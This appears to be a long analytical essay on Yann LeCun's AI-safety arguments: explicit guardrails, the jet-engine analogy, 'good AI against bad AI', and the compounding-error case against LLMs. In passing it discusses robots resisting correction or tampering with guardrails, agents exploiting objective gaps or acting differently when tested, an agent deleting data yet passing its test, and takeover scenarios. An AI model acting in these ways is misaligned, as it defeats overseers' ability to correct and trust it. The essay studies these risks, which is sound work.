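A margin based on past errors is too small if the world changes. Some planners try to detect such changes by running several world models and choosing a more cautious plan when the models' predictions disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this idea with a simulated car that drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The models all made much the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

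Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later, and widens the margin when the two differ. They also tried it on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they gave the world model outdated camera images, their method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative.

This is close to what a careful person does on ice, and LeCun's design could easily include it, since his machine observes the world again after every action or two. But Cao and Bansal point out that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The car can detect a slide before it reaches the wall, whereas if a machine releases a new microbe because it wrongly predicts the microbe is harmless, the first clear sign of the error may be an epidemic.

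### Who could change the guardrails

Leventov doubts that engineers could protect the intrinsic cost from a machine that tries to change it. He says a robot that can tamper with its own parts could also tamper with the module its designers call immutable.

However, LeCun's machine would often have a good reason to leave its guardrails alone, because it judges every plan by its current objective. A plan to delete the 0.5-metre limit and then rush past someone with the knife would break the current limit, so the robot would reject it. The tendency to preserve goals, which made the coffee robot resist correction, would protect the guardrail here.

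This defence works only if the guardrail is part of the objective. If the engineers add it as a separate check on the finished plan, the robot could do its job faster without the check and has a reason to get round it. The defence also fails if the harm comes after the period the robot plans for. A robot that plans one minute ahead has no reason to reject a change that will hurt somebody tomorrow. And a robot that protects its guardrails will protect the flawed ones too, even from engineers who want to fix them.

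The configurator is another weak point. If it can reduce a guardrail's weight to zero, the guardrail can be disabled without being altered. Engineers could prevent the configurator from changing the safety terms, but the system would lose some flexibility.

People may be a bigger problem for guardrails than the machines are. Because a guardrail is explicit, it is easy to inspect but also easy to find and delete, especially if companies release their AI systems openly, as LeCun wants. Vendrov expects the outcome to depend mostly on the people who run the machines, including how much power they give the machines and how carefully they check the machines' plans. Checking costs money. He cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent would then cost 100 times as much, and a company that didn't pay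 for the extra reliability could undercut one that did.

LeCun would answer that society already deals with people who disable safety equipment. Many countries require speed limiters in lorries, for example, and the roads are reasonably safe even though some hauliers switch the limiters off. But this works because one speeding lorry can do only limited damage. If a single superhuman machine without guardrails could threaten everyone, nearly all potential owners of such machines would have to keep the guardrails in place, or LeCun's machines with guardrails would have to stop the others in time.

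An obedient machine can be dangerous even with every guardrail in place. Leventov warns that a totally subservient robot could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, and he thinks some tension between a machine's motives and its owner's might be useful.

### LeCun and Bengio on explicit objectives

In February 2026 LeCun and Bengio argued in public about which kind of AI could be made safe. LeCun called LLMs intrinsically unsafe because they have no explicit objectives. Engineers use an objective to train a chatbot, but the finished chatbot produces one word after another without checking the result against any goal or safety rule, so in LeCun's view there is nowhere to put a guardrail.

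Bengio defended what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would try to understand the world and answer questions about it, with no goals of its own and no power to act. People could use it for research, or to check the plans of a separate AI agent. Before the kitchen robot picked up the knife, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the robot's plan would hurt someone. If the estimate were above a limit people had set, the robot would not be allowed to go ahead.

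The two proposals have a lot in common. Neither man thinks that fine-tuning a language model and letting it act is a good way to build a safe superhuman machine. Both want a system that predicts the consequences of an action before anyone takes it and keeps those predictions separate from the goals. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Leventov suggested that a method from Bengio's research could supply the world model in LeCun's design, though he added that LeCun doesn't like his world models to be probabilistic.

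LeCun and Bengio disagree about what to attach to the predictor. A world model only predicts, so LeCun's machine without its actor and cost module would be similar to Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. LeCun wants to add those modules and rely on the guardrails. Bengio would rather keep the predictor free of goals, because a system without goals has no incentive to describe a plan as safer than it is. That fits his 2019 warning to LeCun that smarter agents get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives.

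Scientist AI would still have some of the problems with guardrails, though. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm. An agent that submits 1,000 dangerous plans may find one that the predictor wrongly passes, just as a planner can find the mistakes in its own world model. This would be harder if the predictor's estimates accurately reflected its uncertainty, because it could then reject plans whose results it can't predict with confidence. Bengio's proposal also depends on people not turning the predictor into an agent. A company with a system that accurately predicts the results of any action would only need to add a goal and a search program to do so, and the agent would probably be worth much more money.

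## The argument that gradual engineering will make AI safe

LeCun expects early versions of his guardrails to fail and engineers to repair them. He thinks other dangerous machines became safe this way, and his favourite example is the jet engine.

### From the turbojet to Seoul

LeCun has set this comparison in at least three different years. In a post reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI now is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity* reports that he chose 1930 at a press event in June 2023 and pointed out that nobody had invented the turbojet by then. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he chose 1960 and imagined engineers building the first transatlantic jet. He said it would be stupid to put a thousand people in it without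 testing it and hope it didn't blow up.

LeCun uses the earlier dates to argue that it is too soon to worry, because nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it. He uses 1960 to argue that builders will test a machine before they rely on it. Someone could easily believe the second argument and doubt the first. Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, and one flew nine years later, so a person who worried about turbojets in 1930 would have been only a little early.

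LeCun told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could fail, but that making turbojets reliable took expertise and decades of fine-tuning. He thinks the people who call AI unsafe are naive about this kind of work. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety.

LeCun gave the latest version of this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Park reports that he was responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and others who had suggested slowing AI development. He claimed that AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. This goes further than his claim in July 2025, when, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the risk to that of aeroplanes under careful engineering and regulation. The newer claim is hard to check because there is no accident rate for machines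 that do not exist yet. In aviation, the authorities wrote many of the safety standards after crashes.

The comparison holds only if people can see and survive the early failures, the makers are under pressure to fix them, and capability grows slowly enough for the fixes to keep up.

### Failures that people can see and survive

The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good example of LeCun's process. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until it split, and found that metal fatigue was the cause. By 1958 a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

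The first round of repairs missed the fault, and the airline learned this only because a second aircraft crashed. Critics of LeCun therefore worry about learning by trial and error. If the first serious failure of a superhuman machine ends human control, nobody will be able to investigate it afterwards, as engineers did when they tested the fuselage in a tank.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose the first generation of a machine has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and engineers halve that chance with each new generation. By the eighth generation it is below 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster across all eight generations is about 19 per cent. Humanity could not recover from extinction the way an industry can recover from the loss of an aircraft.

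LeCun would answer that the early generations will be too weak to cause a disaster of that size. He told TIME in January 2024 that machines will have to pass through simpler forms of intelligence, such as a cat's, before they reach human level. If the first four generations in the example cannot threaten everyone, the chance of an irrecoverable disaster in the next four is only about 1.2 per cent.

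Gradual engineering will make AI safe only if lessons from weak machines carry over to strong ones. Engineers could learn a lot from a robot as clever as a cat about breaking glasses and bumping into people, but not much about a machine that knows when they are testing it. A crack in a wing, by contrast, grows at the same rate whether or not anyone is inspecting it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio notes that engineers design how a deep-learning system learns, not how it behaves, and that the result is so opaque that they have trouble ruling out deception. LeCun's own design might be easier to inspect because it makes explicit plans, but most of the systems companies are now testing and repairing do not use it.

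### The exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky

LeCun and Yudkowsky argued about these questions on Twitter in April 2023. Mowshowitz (2023) transcribed the exchange in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* and called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense". LeCun cited corporate law, as he had with Russell, to argue that people can govern entities more capable than themselves. Mowshowitz replied that one early corporation, the East India Company, had acquired armies and taken over a large part of the planet.

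Yudkowsky doubted that a corporation is superhuman in the way that matters. He wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. He also recalled that Garry Kasparov had won a chess game against a huge team led by four grandmasters. One reader objected that a chess team can make only one move at a time, while most economic work is more like an army, which can do more when it has more people. That is true of building cars, but another reader pointed out that finding a loophole in a law is more like the chess game. A company's record of obeying the law is therefore weak evidence about a machine that is better than any lawyer.

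LeCun also called a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise to superintelligence, "utterly impossible". In another tweet from around that time, he wrote that, at worst, engineers would not find a good way to make the machines safe and "we won't deploy them".

Yudkowsky thinks the worst case is that people discover the problem too late. When SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up that same month, he contrasted fields where engineers can blow up a few rockets and try again with fields where they can't because everyone is dead. A commenter on *The rocket alignment problem part 2* agreed that humanity's chances would be negligible if it had to succeed on its first try. But he rejected the assumption of a single try because he thought people would have plenty of opportunities to learn as language models improved.

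A reader of Mowshowitz's post thought the most important disagreement was about how much warning people will get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop if they could not make AI safe. In his tweet, LeCun assumes that people will get enough warning and that the companies would stop. He also assumes that a machine is harmless until its makers deploy it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

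### Makers who have to fix their faults

Aircraft makers have strong reasons to fix faults in their planes, because passengers and regulators punish them for crashes. Bengio doubts that AI companies will always have equally strong reasons. He cites thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, as an example of what can happen when profit and safety conflict.

Bengio also favors the comparison with aviation, and cites the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model for rules flexible enough to deal with new risks. LeCun included regulation in his own comparison in 2025, so the two agree more here than their quarrels suggest. But Bengio stresses that laws, agencies and treaties can take years or even decades to set up. If people wait for a superhuman machine before they start, regulation may come too late to prevent a disaster.

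LeCun sometimes treats this work as certain to get done. In a public debate in 2023, he suggested that AI poses no existential threat because people will solve the problem. On the other side, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark wanted people to admit that there is a threat so that they would solve it. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the event, compares this to city fires, which rarely spread because there are fire departments. People can reasonably feel safe in a city for that reason, but they still need to keep paying the firefighters.

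Releasing an AI model openly makes it harder to repair. A regulator can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Bengio points out that the owner of a closed system can fix a newly discovered weakness, while an open system stays vulnerable wherever people keep using the old copy. LeCun thinks shared research will lead to faster progress, and it should also let more people find faults. Bengio accepts that, for now, openness may do more good than harm, partly because it lets academics study safety.

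LeCun is still working to spread AI development more widely. He is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to train a large model on data from many countries and companies without moving the data to a central server, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). A project like this could stop one company from controlling AI, but it could also mean that more people have to agree before anyone can withdraw a faulty model.

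### Whether capability will grow slowly enough

LeCun expects slow progress partly because of what machines still cannot do. In Seoul he said that no robot can match a 10-year-old at physical tasks, and that there is a "huge gap" between understanding language and understanding the real world.

LeCun calls a takeover within minutes "ridiculous", and it does seem very unlikely, but people could also be in trouble if the change took months. One reader of Mowshowitz's post sympathised with LeCun about the most extreme scenarios but still put the probability of a takeoff lasting months above 10 per cent.

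LeCun's own timetable may be too fast for his argument. He says that airliners took decades to become very safe, but according to Digital Watch, in July 2025 he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. Suppose that investigators and regulators need two years to trace a fault, agree on a remedy and make everyone adopt it. They have plenty of time if a new generation of machines appears every ten years, but if one appears every six months, makers will have released four more by the time the remedy is in place, perhaps all with the same fault.

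A commenter on the 2019 thread *Debate between Yann Le Cunn Stuart Russell and more* noted that many people expect it to be easy to see when safeguards are needed and to add them then, but that the people trying to build the safeguards expect neither to be easy. The commenter added that this is weak evidence of a crisis, because everyone thinks their own job is hard.

AI could also shorten the time available by doing AI research. Bengio argues that a machine would be dangerous if it matched the best AI researchers, even if it fell short of people at other things. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it nonstop, and they could help build a better system, which would speed up the work again. He thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might then take only months. So even if AI takes as long as LeCun expects to get from a cat's intelligence to a person's, it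 could advance very quickly after that.

The measurements from 2026 are mixed. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, and automating some of the work doesn't shorten steps that take a fixed time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That steady rise is some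 evidence for LeCun's view that there will be no sudden jump, though steady progress can still be too fast for people to fix problems as they arise.

### Good AI against bad AI

If gradual engineering fails somewhere and a dangerous machine escapes control, LeCun expects better machines to stop it. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he told TIME in 2024. He thinks the good AI will win because most people want AI to be safe and useful, and because open research will let these people progress so fast that the "bad guys always trail behind". In 2019 he said that a machine built only to neutralise another would beat a more general one.

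When LeCun compared the good machines to police and armies, his interviewer replied that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that in the United States anyone can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. That may have been true at the time, but it makes guns an odd example to support the idea that good people with powerful tools will keep everyone safe.

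Bengio had challenged LeCun on open release in October 2023, after LeCun posted on Facebook asking the "silent majority" of AI scientists who believed in the technology to speak up. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, Bengio wrote that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI that was safe, and compared giving it away to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that a lot of money was already going into safety, and that the comparison was wrong because people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. But products made for good purposes can still be used to cause harm, as terrorists have done by making bombs from fertiliser.

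Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, supported the comparison with weapons. Bengio granted that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but thought restricting access to the most powerful systems would reduce the harm. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, Bengio worried both about people misusing AI and about machines whose efforts to preserve themselves might threaten humanity. LeCun thought open-source collaboration would help people stay in control.

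In his 2024 essay, Bengio replies to the idea that good AI will win because there are more good people. He doubts that a well-meaning owner is enough to make a machine behave well, since it could still develop harmful instrumental goals. A careless owner could therefore unintentionally end up with a harmful machine. He also argues that a few hostile machines might defeat many good ones if attacking is easier than defending.

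Bengio's main example is a biological weapon. An attacker can develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and it spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. Human armies seldom use such weapons because the pathogen could infect their own side, but a machine trying to eliminate humanity would not have that problem. More intelligence would help the defenders only up to a point. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but most of the world's people waited more than a year for a dose of any vaccine.

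Defenders are better placed in some other fields. If a good AI finds a weakness in a widely used program before a bad one does, the program's owners can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. LeCun could also fairly say that critics often imagine a superhuman machine attacking today's world, when people would by then have almost equally capable machines on their side. That would make a takeover much harder. But the defending machines could be misaligned too, a point raised in the 2019 exchange. Yudkowsky has also suggested that superintelligent machines might cooperate with one another and keep a balance of power that leaves people out.

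The good side may also have less of a numerical advantage than LeCun expects. Bengio notes that training the most advanced systems is becoming so expensive that very few organisations will be able to afford it. Even if millions of well-meaning people owned a copy of a good system, the contest might then depend on two or three companies and whoever had stolen or altered one of their models.

LeCun's two defences also call for progress at different speeds. Engineers took decades to make jets safe, and slower progress would give AI engineers more time to find faults before the next generation of systems arrives. But LeCun wants progress to be "as fast as possible" so that good AI stays ahead of bad AI. If engineers can't fix faults as quickly as he expects, the people racing to stay ahead could build the bad AI themselves.

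## The argument that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun is relaxed about the pace of AI partly because he thinks most of the industry is pursuing the wrong approach. He believes large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much text and computing power companies give them. The best known of his several reasons is a short calculation.

### How small errors add up

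A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide saying that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed". He then explained why on Twitter, in a thread copied on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"). Let e be the probability that any given token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

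(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the probability of a correct answer is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but he said it could not remove the problem. He thought the solution was a model as fluent as an LLM but not autoregressive. In slides for an NYU seminar, he added that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

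The formula sets no fixed limit on what language models can do. An answer has an even chance of being correct at a length of about 0.69/e, which is 69 tokens when e is 1 per cent and 693 when e is 0.1 per cent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) concluded from the same arithmetic that a model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy per step looks hardly any better on a short test but can complete tasks ten times as long.

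### Which assumptions fail

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula assumes every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent, and the model never repairs them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, and that Fridman asked whether the models might correct themselves.

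Repair makes the biggest difference. Someone doing a long sum on paper can notice a slip three lines later and cross it out, and a chatbot can write "wait, that's wrong" and redo the step. Miranda suggests testing a model in which an answer is always either on track or off track. Suppose that it goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step, as before, but that once off track it has a 0.1 chance per step of getting back. In the long run there must be as many returns as departures, so the share of time on track is

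0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 91 per cent

and it stays at that level however long the answer gets.

The 0.1 chance of repair per step is an invented number, and today's agents seem to do worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent it never noticed the mistake. If an agent typically has 20 steps left after its first mistake, a 0.1 chance per step would rescue 88 per cent of runs. The observed 30.5 per cent corresponds to a chance of about 0.02. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from fewer than one in five of its wrong steps.

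The table gives the chance of being on track after a given number of steps, with an error rate of 0.01 throughout.

| Steps | No repair | Repair chance of 0.02 | Repair chance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 67% | 91% |

If a model can repair its mistakes, even unreliably, LeCun's curve doesn't fall to zero. But some mistakes can't be repaired. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, though it still passed its test. If 1 per cent of steps contain an error and one error in a hundred can't be repaired, the chance of avoiding all such errors is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and 37 per cent over 10,000. This chance still falls towards zero, as LeCun argues, but a hundred times more slowly.

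Repair also depends on the agent's environment. Software agents in the same study often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Even useful feedback doesn't always help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that 72 per cent contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. Because they chose only failed runs, their figures can't show how often agents do use such evidence. They also relied on Claude to read the transcripts.

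The assumption that errors are independent is also false, and models can do worse than LeCun's formula predicts as a result. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then rewrote the record of earlier answers to include more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model saw in its own past answers, the more new ones it made, and making the model larger did not help. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every previous answer was wrong. GPT-5, which also reasons first, could add up 2,176 numbers correctly in one go at least 80 per cent of the time. On LeCun's assumptions, that implies an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

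Some tokens are also more likely to be wrong than others. Almost any model can predict the next word after *The cat sat on the*, but the date of a battle is easy to get wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and argue that reliability depends mostly on these. This alone does not refute LeCun, because if an average error rate of 1 per cent falls entirely on 9 per cent of the tokens, each of those has an error rate of about 11 per cent, and a 1,000-token answer is still almost certain to be wrong. Their argument therefore works only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. They think it does, but acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

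How much damage an error does may also depend on what the model is writing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that code should withstand errors better than poetry, because a mistake in code tends to affect only nearby code, while one bad early line can spoil a whole poem.

Errors also accumulate in LeCun's own design, because his world model predicts each state from the one it has just predicted. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes world models whose predictions drift from reality over a long imagined sequence. LeCun would answer that his machine observes the world again after every action or two. That is a good answer, but a language-model agent does the same when it reads the result of each command.

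### What happens on long tasks

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. If LeCun's formula held with minutes in place of tokens, an agent would have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data fairly well. He took it as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

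The fit already looked imperfect. A constant failure rate would make the horizon for 80 per cent success about three times shorter than the one for 50 per cent, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell with time for every model. Agents therefore do better than the formula predicts on tasks beyond their 50 per cent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

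That correction may not last. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk of failure within each task never changes. Agents fail most of the hard tasks early, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks, and the failure rate seems to fall. Zhao tried to separate the two explanations by comparing repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in an older set of METR's data, the results suggested that the risk rises during at least part of a task, though only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In a newer set, the answer depended on how METR had estimated the time people need to complete the tasks.

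The best direct support for LeCun comes from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which tested nine models on simple artificial tasks of different lengths. The kind of curve LeCun predicts fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links. Seven of the nine did this perfectly with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. However, the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by 2026 standards.

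Newer models make far fewer errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR put that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure. If each model's failure rate per minute is constant throughout a task, that rate fell about 270-fold in roughly three years. LeCun had allowed that training could reduce e, but an error rate falling this fast is a weak reason to call the technology doomed.

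Engineers can also correct errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Single models had gone wrong after a few hundred at most. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

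pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about 1 in 100 million per move, which gives a 99 per cent chance of completing all million moves without a mistake. Their system did complete the puzzle without one. But the researchers had split the task into moves themselves, and voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. Nobody can supply such a list of steps for a task like planning a new hospital.

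The formula is correct as algebra, but it is a poor argument for a permanent limit. At most, it shows that a model that can't notice or fix its mistakes will fail at long tasks, as would a person with the same limitation.

### Prediction, planning and unfamiliar questions

LeCun gave Manyika three other reasons in their 2026 conversation, none of which depends on the formula. He thinks language models learn the wrong kind of prediction for the physical world. A model can give every possible next word a probability because the number of words is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. He argues that a machine should therefore predict an abstract summary of what comes next, as JEPA does. His example is astronomy, where the planets' apparent backward motion across the sky makes sense once one treats the Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun.

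This is a strong argument against predicting video pixel by pixel, but a weaker one against language models, because a network that has to predict words may form useful abstractions internally. In a late-2025 debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed to signs that these models develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun also admitted to Manyika that he had been surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, which gives him some reason to be careful about saying how far it can go.

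He also argues that an intelligent machine should plan by searching for an answer, proposing possibilities and checking them, and that "there's no search in a pure LLM". But he noted that the number of possibilities usually grows too fast to check them all, which defeated the early AI researchers who hoped to solve everything by search. Programs that play chess or Go avoid checking every move by using a neural network to suggest the few worth exploring. A language model can similarly suggest which steps to explore in the search for a proof or a computer program.

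LeCun's remaining worry is that nobody can train a model on every question. Companies pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of others on which, he says, a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. However, LeCun himself mentioned a way to do without the experts. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, so a model can practise on millions of new problems and learn from the results. This doesn't help with questions whose answers a computer can't check, such as whether to take a job in another city.

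### What a child sees and what a model reads

To show how much language models are missing, LeCun compares their training data with what a small child sees. He told TIME in January 2024 that a large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens of roughly 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which gives

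16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or more than 50 times as much. (The published interview says 60,000 hours at one point, which looks like a slip.)

In the debate with Brown, LeCun's figures no longer put the child ahead. According to The Decoder, he said that an LLM might now be trained on 30 trillion words and that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the largest models. But the same report gives the optic nerve's speed as 20 megabytes a second, which would again make the child's total about 10¹⁵ bytes, so one of the numbers must be wrong by a factor of ten.

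The exact total may not matter much, because bytes are a bad measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method, a child staring at a white wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes, far more than the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His interviewer at TIME objected that text contains the history of human knowledge, while a child's eyes supply mostly basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is common sense that people learn before they can speak, and that it is not in text at all. He has a point, since people don't learn to catch a ball by reading. But children born blind also develop plenty of common sense, without any of the visual data in his calculation. He could say that they learn through touch and hearing, but that would mean the optic nerve data he counted is not the important part.

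The comparison works better as an argument about efficiency. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM needs, so people must be learning in some better way. But a less efficient method might still reach the same level of ability, just as aeroplanes fly despite using far more energy than geese.

### LeCun's predictions

In January 2022 LeCun gave Lex Fridman an example of something he thought no model could learn from text: if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed this was too obvious for anyone to write down, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots soon answered questions about this correctly, including early ones that had learned only from text. This may be partly because people began discussing his example online, where it could enter the training data of later models. But the chatbots also answered correctly about similar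 cases, such as a vase on a trolley or a hat on a horse.

LeCun could reply that giving the right answer is different from understanding it, but his original claim was that the models would not learn the fact. He underestimated how much of the physical world people describe without meaning to. Plenty of novels mention a waiter bumping into a table, for example, even if nobody writes an essay explaining that cups move with tables.

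His 2024 remarks to TIME can also be checked. He said that LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, partly because they could not plan anything they had not been trained on. Later in the interview, when explaining why current systems would not help anyone make a biological weapon, he said that they "can't invent new things" and would roughly "regurgitate" their training data. These were claims about existing models, and some of them were fair. By October 2026, in remarks in Seoul reported by Park, he was making an exception for mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, because both fields reward original work, but they are also fields in which a computer can check the answers.

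LeCun's claims about robots have held up better. He complained in the debate with Brown that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, even though a child learns the basics of gravity in a few months. The robots people can buy for their homes still generally can't do these chores.

### The record in late 2026

LeCun's claim is hardest to reconcile with recent results in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The following month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that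 a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if mathematicians find mistakes in many of the manuscripts, "regurgitate" does not accurately describe how these models produced their results.

Software has changed almost as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did.

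ARC-AGI-3 is closer to LeCun's worry about unfamiliar questions. Its small game worlds come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent at the test's release in March 2026. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software the foundation uses for every model and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The lower figure is fairer for comparing models. Astra still missed more than a third of the score on that measure, but a system that knew only what it had read should not come close to 62.7 per cent.

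These games take place on a grid, without slippery objects or spills, and LeCun's case is strongest in the physical world. His comparison of self-driving cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in 20 hours, points to a real gap in how quickly machines learn. But the gap is not clear evidence against language models in particular, because robot arms using V-JEPA 2, which was built on LeCun's own ideas, were not ready for kitchen work either.

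### Whether the claim can still be tested

LeCun has a reply to much of this record. He told Manyika that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate neural network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He calls this method a very primitive form of search, because it works with strings of tokens instead of an abstract representation of the problem. The same reply could also apply to models that have learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers.

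It is reasonable to distinguish pure LLMs from other AI systems, since a different kind of system could reach human-level intelligence without refuting a claim that pure LLMs can't. But the leading companies now sell systems that reason, use tools and check their work, so the limits of pure LLMs are weak evidence about the systems people are arguing over.

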